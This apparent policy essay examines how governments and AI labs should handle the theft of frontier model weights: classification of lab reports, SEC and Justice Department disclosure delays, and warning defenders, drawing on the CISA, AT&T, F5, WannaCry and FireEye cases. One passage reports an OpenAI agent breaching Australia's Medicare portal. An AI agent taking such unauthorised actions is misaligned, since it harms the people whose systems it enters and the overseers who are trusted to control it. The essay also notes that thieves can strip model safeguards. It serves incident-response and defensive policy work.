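| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 5 days from awareness | Confidential, but the public can request documents | Probably |
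| China's 2025 measures | Provincial internet regulator, for most companies | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Officials must protect trade secrets | Probably, if serious enough |

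## What a government may do with a confidential report

When a lab reports a theft to a US agency, the report will usually start as sensitive but unclassified material, a category for which the White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010) set common handling rules. Officials can discuss such material with lab staff who have no security clearance. They can also classify the report later, and any version that includes intelligence about the thief will almost certainly be classified. Classification protects spies and investigations, but it can prevent the lab's own engineers and directors from learning who stole from them.

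### Who can classify a report

The main rules are in the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), better known as Executive Order 13526. An official can classify information for the first time only if it meets four conditions:

1. The official has "original classification authority". The President, the Vice President and certain agency heads have it, and they can delegate it in writing.
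2. The US government owns or controls the information, or it was produced by or for the government.
3. The information belongs to one of eight categories, which include intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
4. The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that its release could reasonably cause.

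The condition about ownership and control protects a private lab. The lab owns its weights, logs and emails, so an official cannot classify them just because a foreign government wants them. The agency controls the copy of the report it receives and could probably classify it, but the lab's originals would stay unclassified.

Labs that work for the government have less freedom. If a contractor's staff produce information they believe should be classified, they must protect it and promptly send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

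### How ordinary facts become secret

Suppose a lab reports that an intruder sent its data to a particular internet address. An NSA analyst recognises the address from a secret operation against a foreign intelligence service and writes a memo linking the incident to that operation. The memo must carry the same classification as the intelligence it draws on. This is called derivative classification, and the analyst needs no original classification authority to do it, because the order lets people who summarise or reuse classified information apply its markings to what they write.

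Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something that meets the order's test. For example, a list of every lab that had reported a theft, with dates, might show a foreign intelligence service which of its operations had gone unnoticed.

The government may also hold secrets about the lab's own product. In a June 2026 order, the White House told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. A memo that used those results to explain what a stolen model could do would also be classified, although downstream defenders need that information most.

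Officials must mark which parts of a document are classified and, where practicable, put them in a separate addendum. A lab should ask for both at its first meeting with investigators. It should also keep a dated record of everything its staff found before any classified briefing, so it can later show that a fact came from its own logs.

### Why nuclear information is different

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of atomic weapons and the production of nuclear material is "Restricted Data," which is secret from the moment someone creates it until an official decides to release it. The government applies the Act even to private work done without public money. Executive Order 13526 leaves these rules in place.

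Courts have not settled how far the Act can restrict private publication. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the question.

The Atomic Energy Act does not cover model weights in general. But a report that quoted a stolen model's answers about nuclear weapon design might contain Restricted Data even before an official read it. The lab should describe the model's abilities in this area in general terms and ask the Energy Department how to send the details. Congress could likewise make frontier weights secret from the start, but then nearly everyone who worked on them would need a clearance.

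### What classification does to the lab

To see classified information, a person needs a favorable decision on their eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. This affects several groups on whom a lab would normally rely:

| Group | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Uncleared engineers | They can work from the lab's logs but may not see the intelligence that would tell them where to look. |
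| Board | Directors may have to approve a public statement or a costly shutdown without knowing who the thief was. |
| Foreign staff | The US normally clears only its own citizens, so some of the people who know the model best cannot help with the secret part of the investigation. |
| Insurers | They can examine the lab's evidence but not the government's attribution. Many cyber policies exclude state-backed attacks, so the secret part may decide whether they pay. |
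| Customers | They can hear what the lab found for itself and whatever the agency agrees to release. |

The order has an emergency exception that lets an agency head disclose classified information to uncleared people when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Officials must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and the information stays classified. If a thief were about to use a stolen model against hospitals, the FBI could use this exception to brief an uncleared engineer. Keeping a lab's board informed would probably not qualify.

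A lab employee with a clearance can challenge a classification and appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. The executive order on classification forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. These rules are good, but enforcement is weak because the order gives outsiders no right to enforce them in court.

### What Congress can learn

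Members of Congress do not need clearances to see classified information, though their staff do. But the agency that receives a lab's report largely controls what it sends them and may brief only the intelligence committees. The National Security Act requires the President to keep those committees informed of US intelligence activities, and a foreign theft from a private company does not obviously count as one. Unless Congress passes one of the pending bills that would require agencies to notify it, the agency might not tell any legislator about the report.

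Telling legislators also carries the risk that they will repeat the information in public. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told an open hearing of the Senate banking committee that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", attributing the claim to the head of the NSA. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), the tool was an Anthropic model that US agencies had been using to look for weaknesses. The NSA declined to comment. The public arguably gained from hearing this, but a similar remark about a theft could alert an intruder whom the FBI was still watching.

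### Sharing a report with allies

Allies may need to know about a theft because the thief could use the model against any country, or could have moved the weights through servers in Germany or Japan. If the report now contains another agency's intelligence, the agency holding the report needs a legal basis to share it abroad, such as a statute, an instruction from the President or the other agency's consent. In the example of the internet address, CISA would normally ask the NSA before telling its British counterpart.

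US agencies also receive secrets from allies. The order presumes that releasing a foreign government's confidential information would damage national security, and requires agencies to protect it at least as well as that government does. So if an agency warns a lab using information from British intelligence, the lab may never learn the source.

Under Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act, the European Commission and member states may, but need not, exchange confidential information, including labs' reports, with regulators in non-EU countries that have agreed to protect it. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to seek information this way because the EU's AI Office may receive reports that matter to American security. They also suggest drawing on the UK's AI Security Institute for expertise. Article 78(5) would be awkward for the United States to use because it has no general AI regulator,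 and an agreement would have to settle whether the FBI or NSA could see what the EU sent.

If a lab owes the EU a report while the US government is keeping the thief's identity secret, the lab can send what it found in its own logs, but not a name it learned in a classified briefing. It should agree on the wording with the FBI before the deadline, because even saying that the report leaves something out could reveal too much.

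American officials should share with allied governments the traces the intruder left and what the stolen model can do, but leave out the model's design, because those governments have their own AI companies to support.

### The 2024 breach of CISA's systems

A collection of reports about labs' weaknesses would itself be worth stealing, because a lab's account of a theft would be useful to an attacker. In January 2024 a hacker compromised two of CISA's systems. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* explains that chemical plants had used one of them, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, to file lists of their dangerous chemicals, assessments of their weaknesses, and security plans.

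The hacker exploited flaws in remote-access equipment made by Ivanti. On 19 January, CISA had ordered federal agencies to deal with those flaws, and it says it quickly followed its own order. The intrusion began four days after the order. CISA told a senator that it learned of the intrusion from a security researcher and a supplier. Grassley (2025) published that reply, along with a notice that the Department of Homeland Security had sent to Congress.

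| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23–26 January | The hacker has access to the chemical security system |
| 26 January | CISA starts its response and isolates the system |
| 25 March | Homeland Security decides that this was a "major incident" |
| 29 March | Homeland Security notifies committees in Congress |
| 20 June | CISA writes to the chemical companies |

The companies waited almost five months for that letter (CISA, 2024). It was the agency's first official disclosure of the breach, although officials had been confirming it to reporters since March, as TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* notes.

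CISA told the companies that it had found no evidence of data theft, but according to the notice to Congress, it had limited visibility into an "antiquated" system and so "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". The system held personal data on 506,191 people, which the plants had submitted for terrorism checks. CISA had no contact details for these people, so it had to ask the plants to notify them.

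The chemical companies may have lost nothing, because CISA had encrypted the data and its investigators found no sign that the hacker had moved beyond the Ivanti device. Even so, a lab has good reason to give CISA the most sensitive details only in person. Moving reports to a classified network would help, but if Warner's remark was accurate, a thief with a model as capable as Anthropic's might get into that network too. The law should also require an agency to tell a lab within days if someone may have read its report.

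### When the agency does not act

A well-protected report is useless if nobody acts on it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that its agent had breached Australia's Medicare portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. The delay was OpenAI's fault, but governments can at least publish an address that someone monitors around the clock.

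State laws do little to ensure a response to a report. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that they do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep. Arnold and Llerena write that some of these laws also restrict states from sharing assessments of how labs use their models internally. A state office could hold important information that it cannot freely share with anyone who has the expertise to use it.

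Fischer and Presta report that the European AI Office judged OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in insufficient and opened an investigation.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes giving the receiving agency a similar role in the United States. Developers would report within 24 hours. The agency would coordinate emergency containment where appropriate and get access to the model and documents to find the cause. It could also require all relevant developers to fix the same weakness. That power would be especially useful after a theft. If a spy got in through a supplier that several labs used, all of them would have to close the gap. But Ortega's plan covers models already released to the public, so Congress would have to extend it to stolen unreleased models.

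Any such law should also require the agency to name a responsible official within hours of receiving a report and to record whom it decided to warn. Otherwise nobody could later tell whether the agency chose not to warn someone or overlooked the report.

### Customer, regulator and opponent in court

The government that receives a report may have other business with the lab. In 2026 Anthropic dealt with the US government in at least three other roles:

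- *Customer.* Intelligence agencies used its model to test their classified systems.
- *Export regulator.* In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on the company, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The Associated Press reports that the administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models, and that Anthropic disabled them for every customer in order to comply.
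- *Opponent in court.* In May the company and the Pentagon argued before a federal appeals court about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a national security threat.

Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that a judge at that hearing said "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", even though Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary, had questioned the company's motives and trustworthiness in a memo. Michael is now designing the federal reporting system for Anthropic and its rivals.

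Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably worry about sending an account of the company's security failures to Michael, who had argued that Anthropic could not be trusted, though none of this shows that he would misuse a report. CIRCIA limits how a report can be used against its sender, but those limits apply only to reports made to CISA, and they may not stop an agency from deciding to buy from another company.

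The office that receives reports should therefore not buy from labs, license their exports or litigate against them. It should log everyone who reads a report, and officials in those other roles should need a written reason to see one. CISA comes closer to this than the Pentagon does. Some conflict of interest will remain in any agency because they all answer to the same President, so someone outside the executive branch also needs to know that the report exists.

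### Deadlines and later publication

An official who classifies information must set a date or event for its release. The default is 10 years if the official cannot choose an earlier date or event, and the limit is normally 25. Ten years is far too long to withhold information about the theft of an AI model, which may be obsolete in two. The executive order on classification already lets the official choose a better release point, such as the day investigators confirm that the intruder is gone and the flaw is fixed. Congress could make that the default for thefts from labs, with an outer limit of perhaps a year unless an official justified an extension in writing.

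Members of the public can ask an agency to review a classified document for release, but the agency may refuse to confirm that the document exists. The order also exempts from such review any information from presidential committees and from White House bodies that only advise the President. The Super Intelligence Force may be one of these, which is another reason for a lab to send its full account to CISA.

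The law on breaches of federal systems is a useful model for telling legislators about thefts from labs, but its deadline starts too late. An agency has seven days to notify Congress after it decides that a breach is a major incident. Homeland Security notified Congress four days after deciding that the CISA breach was one, but it had taken 59 days to decide. The deadline for thefts from labs should run from the day the agency receives the report, so that officials cannot postpone it by debating how serious the theft is.

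Current federal policy does not provide for later publication. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the White House's framework for reviewing new models has no process for public incident reporting. In August officials told companies that they would not publish the framework itself, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Congress could require the agency to publish an account of its own conduct once the danger has passed, stating when it received the report, whom it warned and how long that took. Because labs might fear exposure, the agency could leave out the lab's name and technical details, and the public could still judge how officials performed.

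## When to delay disclosure so as not to alert the attacker

A public statement about a theft can tip off the intruders, so a lab that is still working out how they got in usually has good reason to delay one for days or a few weeks. That reason weakens once the lab has removed the intruders, and it never justifies keeping the theft from government investigators.

### Finding every way in before closing any

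Skilled intruders rarely depend on a single way into a network. They steal passwords, create accounts and install hidden programs on several machines so that they can return if someone finds one of these footholds. If a lab closes only one, the intruders will notice and switch to another, perhaps with tools that the lab doesn't know how to detect. Investigators therefore prefer to find all the footholds quietly, then remove them within a few hours by resetting passwords, disabling accounts, blocking the intruders' addresses and rebuilding the affected machines.

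A public statement made while the lab is still mapping the intrusion would ruin its plan to remove the intruders. But waiting does not guarantee that the removal will succeed. The Democratic National Committee's contractors cleared its network over a weekend in June 2016, days before the break-in became public, and American prosecutors later alleged that one Russian malware program stayed there until October. A lab that waits until it is certain the intruders have gone may never disclose the incident publicly.

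### Watching an intruder or shutting them out

Investigators can learn a lot by watching intruders for a while before removing them, though the intruders can keep stealing in the meantime. The files they open show whether they want weights, training methods or staff emails. The servers they send data to may also hold files from other victims, and the intruders' tools and working hours can help identify them.

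For weights, that risk can be very large. Suppose intruders are copying a two-terabyte model slowly enough to take 122 days, and the lab notices when they have 60% of it. At that pace, they need another 49 days to finish. If they became alarmed and sent the rest at 100 megabytes a second, they would need only a little over two hours.

If intruders are still copying a model, the lab should stop the transfer at once, even if this alerts them, because an incomplete copy is worth far less than a complete one and may not run at all. The lab might disguise the reason, for example by taking the storage system offline for what looks like routine maintenance, and then watch what the intruders do in the rest of the network.

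If the intruders already have the whole model, watching them risks less, though they could still take research secrets or tamper with the lab's software. A lab should agree to an FBI request to watch only if it can keep the intruders away from everything they have not yet taken. It should also ask what the FBI hopes to learn and set a date for the watching to end.

### Venona and the price of protecting a source

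Sometimes officials want a delay because a public statement would reveal how they learned of the incident. If the only evidence of a theft came from a spy agency's access to the thief's server, the thief could infer from any announcement that someone had been looking at that server.

Venona, the secret American project to decrypt Soviet messages, shows the value and the drawbacks of protecting such a source. In 1943 US Army codebreakers began studying telegrams between Moscow and Soviet missions abroad. The Soviet cipher would have been unbreakable if each page of its random key had been unique, but the Soviets had printed some pages twice. By comparing messages that shared a page, the codebreakers recovered all or part of nearly 3,000 telegrams over the next 37 years.

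The telegrams helped investigators identify Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had given the Soviets atomic bomb designs, and Donald Maclean, a British diplomat. Soviet officers referred to their agents by cover names, so the FBI had to match each name to a person using details such as travel dates, which could take years. If the Soviets had known which telegrams the Americans could read, they could have pulled those agents out before the FBI identified them.

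Secrecy also let some spies go free. The government would not show the telegrams in court, so prosecutors needed a confession or other evidence. Fuchs confessed, but Theodore Hall, another physicist who had passed on bomb secrets, did not and never faced charges.

Meanwhile, Moscow had found out about the project. William Weisband, a linguist who worked alongside the codebreakers, told Soviet intelligence about it in the 1940s. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet spy, learned about it in 1949. Maclean fled to the Soviet Union in 1951, just before the British planned to question him. The United States published the telegrams only in 1995, so for more than 40 years the Soviet government knew more about Venona than the American public did.

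Secrecy still had some value because it hid exactly which telegrams the Americans had read. But an agency that asks a lab to keep quiet should be able to tell at least one cleared executive what the thief doesn't yet know, and should check regularly that the thief still doesn't know it.

### The Attorney General's power to postpone disclosure

The SEC (2023), which regulates US financial markets, requires publicly traded companies to disclose "material" cybersecurity incidents, meaning those a reasonable shareholder would probably consider important. A company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material. If it is, the company has four business days from that decision to disclose it in a public filing under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K.

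The theft of a frontier model would probably be material to a company whose main business is its models, since the SEC gives harm to competitiveness as an example of a material impact. A much larger company, such as Google's parent Alphabet, could more easily argue that losing one model was not material.

The Attorney General can let a company delay the filing by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk.

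| Period | Maximum delay | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days after the filing was due | Disclosure poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety |
| Second | 30 more days | That risk continues |
| Final | 60 more days | Extraordinary circumstances and a continuing risk to national security |
| After 120 days | Set by the SEC | The Attorney General says more delay is necessary and the SEC grants an exemption |

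The Record's *FBI explains how companies can delay SEC cyber incident disclosures* gives the delay periods in business days, but the SEC rule uses calendar days. A lab that counted business days would file late.

Many companies had wanted broader exceptions. Some asked to wait until they had contained an incident, and others wanted a delay during any police investigation. A few suggested filing a confidential report that the SEC would unseal later. One trade association warned that disclosure "may alert malicious actors that we have uncovered their illegal activities".

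The SEC accepted that some risk of tipping off attackers would remain, but thought that investors' need for timely information justified it. It pointed to evidence that late disclosure leaves shares wrongly priced, and that attackers and employees can profit by trading before the news comes out. It also let companies leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder their response. Leaving out details helps only a little when spies are still in the network, because they learn from any announcement that the lab has noticed the breach.

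The rule may not last. According to LexBlog, financial trade associations have petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, arguing that it forces companies to disclose too early and exposes them to lawsuits over incomplete statements. The rule was still in force in April 2026, when SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) proposed changes to disclosure requirements. If the SEC rescinded the rule, publicly traded labs would have more freedom to choose when to disclose a theft and would no longer need the Attorney General's agreement to wait.

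### What counts as a reason for delay

The Department of Justice (2023) asks whether disclosing the incident would be dangerous, and not whether the incident itself is. The theft of a very dangerous model would therefore not qualify on its own. The lab or an agency would have to show that a public statement would make things worse, for one of these reasons:

- The intruders used a flaw that has no fix yet, and the statement could lead others to exploit it.
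- The affected system holds information that the government considers sensitive, and disclosure would expose it to further attack.
- The company or the government is repairing critical infrastructure or another critical system, and the intruders would learn that someone had noticed them.
- The statement could reveal a confidential source, national security information or sensitive police information.
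- The government is about to arrest someone, seize servers or otherwise disrupt the attackers.

A state's theft of model weights could at first meet several of these grounds for delay. Eun Young Choi, then a senior Justice Department official, said in 2023 that a state's use of a previously unknown flaw was more likely to justify a delay than ordinary phishing, according to The Record. But once the lab has fixed the flaw and removed the intruders, further delay would be justified only if it protected a source or a planned operation.

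The Department of Justice can also approve a partial delay. A lab might announce a theft but withhold its date or size. The rule permits delay but does not require it, so officials cannot use it to stop a lab from disclosing. Under the guidelines, an agency should get the company's agreement before requesting a delay.

### How a company asks for a delay

The FBI handles the requests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *DOJ, FBI Issue Guidance on SEC Cyber Disclosure* (2023) sets out the procedure:

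1. The company contacts the FBI as early as possible, even before it decides whether the incident is material. Making contact does not count as deciding that it is.
2. When it decides that the incident is material, it immediately emails a request, or sends one through CISA, the Secret Service or another suitable agency. The request covers the type of attack, how the intruders got in, what they affected, any suspects and the state of repairs. It must give the date, time and time zone of the company's decision.
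3. The FBI aims to process the request within two hours. It checks that the company is publicly traded and that the request came at the same time as the decision, searches its own records and refers the case to the Justice Department.
4. The Justice Department decides. The four business days keep running while it does so, and the company needs a filing ready in case the answer is no.
5. During a delay, the company passes on any new facts that bear on the risk.

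A request for a second delay period should arrive at least five business days before the first one ends. The Justice Department can also end a delay early, and the company then has four business days to file, according to Paul Weiss' *The DOJ & FBI Release Guidance Regarding New Form 8-K Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*.

A lab can easily lose the right to delay disclosure by asking too late. If its lawyers declare a theft material on Monday and ask for a delay on Wednesday, the FBI will refuse to process the request. A lab should therefore draft the request before deciding whether a theft is material. It should also stop everyone who knows about the theft from trading its shares.

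An approved delay postpones only this filing. Deadlines for reporting to other authorities, such as the five-day deadline in the EU's code of practice, still apply.

### The delays at AT&T and F5

The phone company AT&T was allowed to delay disclosure twice in 2024. It learned on 19 April that someone claimed to have copied its call logs (Friedman, 2024, *AT&T discloses information to SEC on cyber incident*). The theft affected nearly all its customers. F5, which makes networking and security products, was allowed to delay disclosure in 2025 after hackers working for a state broke in.

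| | AT&T | F5 |
|---|---|---|
| Company learns of the breach | 19 April 2024 | 9 August 2025 |
| Justice Department approves a delay | 9 May and 5 June | 12 September |
| Company files publicly | 12 July | 15 October |
| Days from learning to filing | 84 | 67 |

AT&T (2024) reported that the stolen records did not include customers' names, but that public online tools could often match a number to a name. Some records also identified the cell sites that phones had used. People with a reason to hide whom they had called got no public warning for 12 weeks. Senator Charles Grassley asked the company why it had waited so long.

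The delay was probably meant to help police make arrests rather than to hide that AT&T knew about the theft, since the thief had already announced it. AT&T said in its filing that it was working with law enforcement to arrest those involved, and that it understood police had caught at least one person. But the Justice Department did not publish its reasons for the delay, so outsiders cannot check whether secrecy helped.

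F5's case is closer to a theft from a frontier lab. The intruders had "long-term, persistent access" and took source code and details of flaws that F5 had not finished fixing, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025). F5 released fixes on the day it filed, and the American and British cyber agencies put out alerts. The delay let customers act as soon as they heard the news, but it also meant that a foreign state had details of the flaws for at least 67 days while most customers did not know to be careful. F5 (2025) confirmed one Justice Department approval for the delay, which came 34 days after F5 discovered the breach.

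### When delay protects very little

Intruders often already know that the lab is aware of them. They may have seen their passwords stop working or read staff messages about the investigation, and blackmailers announce the theft themselves. Signs that intruders know include wiped logs, a sudden change of tools and a burst of copying. Once a lab sees these signs, intruders can learn little from a public statement, though it might still reveal which of their footholds the lab has found.

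After attackers have stolen a model's weights, delaying disclosure can still protect the search for their remaining footholds, the evidence, and any chance of seizing the server that holds the copy. But the case for delay is weaker than it was before the theft, because delay cannot recover the weights and the people who might be harmed by the stolen model are at greater risk if they are not warned.

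The hardest problem is that delay suits managers who want to avoid embarrassment. A chief executive who fears lawsuits or a fall in the share price can claim to be worried about alerting a spy. Neither of the reasons OpenAI's executives reportedly gave for their silence in 2023 was about catching the hacker. A company probably has no real operational reason for delay if it can't name the step that publicity would spoil, who is carrying it out and when they expect to finish.

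### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a lab waits *T* days before it discloses a theft. Let *p(T)* be the chance that disclosure on that day spoils the response, *C* the cost if it does, and *h* the daily harm to people who could have protected themselves if someone had warned them. The expected cost of waiting is then:

cost = *p(T)* × *C* + *h* × *T*

The numbers below are invented. *C* is 100, and *p* falls quickly at first, as the lab finds the main footholds, and then slowly.

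| Day of disclosure | *p* | Cost if *h* = 2 | Cost if *h* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 30 | 90 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 65 | 245 |

With a daily harm of 2, day 10 is the best of the three dates. Day 30 is worse than disclosing at once, because waiting from day 10 to day 30 reduces the risk to the response by only 5 points and adds 40 points of harm. With a daily harm of 8, the lab should disclose immediately.

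Waiting from day 0 to day 10 saves 50 points but adds 10*h* points of harm, where *h* is the daily harm, so it makes sense only if *h* is below 5. Waiting from day 10 to day 30 saves only 5 more points and adds 20*h*, so *h* would have to be below 0.25, a threshold 20 times lower.

The same formula favors immediate disclosure when the case for secrecy is weak. If the intruders already know everything they could learn from a statement, *p* is zero on every date and only the harm from waiting is left. If the weights have already been taken and there is less to save, *C* might be 30. With *h* at 2, the total expected harm is then 18 if the lab discloses on day 0 and 23 if it waits until day 10, so it should disclose at once.

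Nobody can measure these quantities well. *C* and *h* put spoiled investigations and attacks on hospitals on the same scale, and a manager who wants to stay silent can choose numbers that favour silence. *h* may also start low and jump when the thief gets the stolen model running. The calculation is most useful for making people state their assumptions. Someone who wants to wait 30 days has to argue either that the daily harm is tiny or that the response will still be fragile after ten days.

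### Why each audience gets its own date

Both *p* and *h* depend on who is told. Telling a few investigators in person might carry a 2% chance of alerting the intruders, which is an expected loss of 2 points in this example. Waiting ten days to tell them would lose at least 20 points if the daily harm is 2, and *p* should fall faster with their help. Labs should therefore tell the government immediately, even when they should delay telling the public.

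Private warnings also change the best date for the public statement. Suppose the daily harm is 8 because hospitals and banks don't know to prepare. If restricted warnings to the most exposed organisations reduce it to 2, the best date in the table moves from day 0 to day 10. A lab that refuses to warn anyone privately therefore has a much weaker case for public delay.

But each extra recipient adds a risk of a leak. If 50 organisations each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the warning to the intruders on the first day, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. If we treat a leak as equivalent to public disclosure on day 0, warning them privately and going public on day 10 has an expected harm of about 50, compared with 60 for telling everyone at once. With 100 organisations, the expected harm rises to about 62, and the lab would do slightly better to go public immediately. The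 exact numbers matter little, but a lab should either limit a private warning to a small group or be ready to publish.

### What should end a delay

A lab should write down its reasons on the day it decides to wait, along with the events that will end the delay. It should go public when any of these happens:

- **The secret is out.** The intruders show that they know, or a journalist has the story.
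- **People are in danger.** Someone uses the stolen model in an attack, or seems about to, and a public warning would help those at risk.
- **The clean-up is done.** The lab has removed the footholds it knows about and has seen no sign of the intruders for an agreed period, such as a week. If the government still has a source or an operation to protect, it should make its own case for more time.
- **The operation is over.** The police have made the arrest or seized the server, or have given up.
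- **The agreed date arrives.** Two weeks is a sensible first limit for a lab that has no legal duty to publish sooner. An extension should need new evidence, because the original reasons will always sound as good as they did at the start.

Someone who would not suffer from the bad publicity should approve any extension of the delay. An independent director is better placed than the head of security, whose failures disclosure may reveal, but directors also care about the share price. For a long delay, the lab should ask the Justice Department or the FBI to put its request for delay in writing, with an end date. The lab should keep a public statement ready throughout and update it as the facts change, since it may have only an hour's notice before the story appears.

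## Warning the defenders who would face a stolen model

No US law clearly requires a lab to warn hospitals, banks or software makers that someone has stolen a model and could use it against them. A lab should warn them anyway if the model can do dangerous things that freely available models cannot, because the people at risk have few other ways of finding out. The lab should first warn the few organisations that can develop a fix, then tell everyone else when the fix is ready or the theft becomes public.

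The abilities that matter most are finding flaws in software and helping people develop biological weapons. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards offer little protection after a theft, because a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

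### Who could act, and how

Each group of defenders needs different facts from the lab:

| Defender | What it could do | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Other frontier labs | Search their own systems for the same intruder | The traces the intruder left |
| Cloud providers | Look for customers running the stolen model on rented machines | The model's size, structure and file fingerprints |
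| Software maintainers | Fix the flaws that the model can find | The flaws themselves |
| Infrastructure operators | Install fixes, take exposed systems offline and put more staff on watch | Which systems to protect first |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA | Check orders and buyers more strictly | Which kinds of order should worry them |
| Health agencies | Watch for unusual illness and check stocks of treatments | The broad type of threat and how likely it is |

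Software maintainers can probably do the most. The lab still has its own copy of the model, so it can use it to search widely used software for flaws and report them to the maintainers. The thief may find different flaws, and a small team of volunteers can't fix hundreds of flaws in a week, but each fix removes one possible attack.

Cloud providers are less able to detect a stolen model. A file fingerprint only identifies an exact copy, so a thief can defeat it by encrypting the weights or changing a few numbers. A state would probably run the model on its own machines anyway.

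Many DNA sellers screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign toxins so that this screening missed the orders. The team shared a fix privately with sellers before publishing, so restricted warnings can work in biology too. Health agencies could do little with a vague warning that someone might one day misuse a model, and a lab should tell them mainly so they can prepare quietly.

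### The NSA's stolen tools and WannaCry

The theft of hacking tools from the NSA is probably the closest precedent for the theft of a dangerous model. One tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a Washington Post story.

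| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes some NSA tools |
| January 2017 | The group lists other tools that it holds |
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a fix for the EternalBlue flaw |
| 14 April | The group publishes EternalBlue |
| 12 May | Criminals' WannaCry program uses EternalBlue to spread around the world |

After the first release, Obama administration officials decided that the tools had lost much of their value for spying and that the NSA should alert the companies concerned. The NSA reportedly then told Microsoft about EternalBlue, but the date is not public and the agency did not comment on the story. Nextgov's *Microsoft says it's all patched up* (2017) notes that Microsoft said in April that only reporters had contacted it about the published material, but this statement does not rule out an earlier warning about the flaw.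 Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) adds that Microsoft normally thanks whoever reports a flaw but credited nobody for this one. The missing credit is consistent with a tip from an intelligence agency but does not prove there was one.

The reported warning came early enough to be useful. Microsoft released a fix a month before the Shadow Brokers leaked the tools and 59 days before WannaCry. After the leak, Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) listed nine tools that earlier updates had dealt with and said that the other three did not work on supported products. Without the warning, anyone could have used EternalBlue against almost every Windows computer. But the fix came about seven months after the Shadow Brokers' first release, and someone hostile had the tools throughout that time.

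Defenders were told too little. Microsoft's March update contained the fix but did not mention a theft. Fortune (2017) reports that security experts spent the day of the leak warning people about flaws Microsoft had already fixed, because they were testing the tools on computers without the update. Microsoft cleared this up only late that evening. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, told the Washington Post that no senior official had told the world how serious the flaw was. Saying so in March would have helped attackers look for it, but it might also have persuaded more organisations to install the update.

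WannaCry locked the files on infected computers and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals, and staff cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. It would have done more damage if a security researcher had not found a way to switch it off that evening.

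NHS Digital, which ran the service's national computer systems, had told the hospitals on 17 March and 28 April to install Microsoft's fix. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the fix was available. But NHS Digital had no formal way to check whether hospitals had followed its advice and no power to make them follow it. It had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Its own review found that organisations with fairly good security mostly followed its advice and the vulnerable ones did not.

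A lab that warned hospitals about a stolen model would probably get the same uneven response, and it would have less time. In July 2026 attackers were using a flaw in WordPress, the website software, about 90 minutes after the fix came out, according to *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), a report by UT Austin's security centre, RSOC. An early warning is now of little benefit to an organisation that takes two months to install a fix.

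### FireEye's disclosure

FireEye, an American security company, was much more open about the theft of the hacking tools it used to test customers' defences. In late November 2020, its staff noticed a second phone registered to an employee's account and asked the employee, who had not registered it. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, suspected Russian intelligence and went to see the NSA just before Thanksgiving, according to Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021).

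On 8 December, about two weeks later, FireEye announced the theft. In the same notice, FireEye (2020) published hundreds of countermeasures, rules that let common security products recognise the stolen tools. It also listed the software flaws that people needed to fix to make the tools less effective. FireEye had already given the countermeasures to partners and government agencies, and CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020) directed defenders to them the same day.

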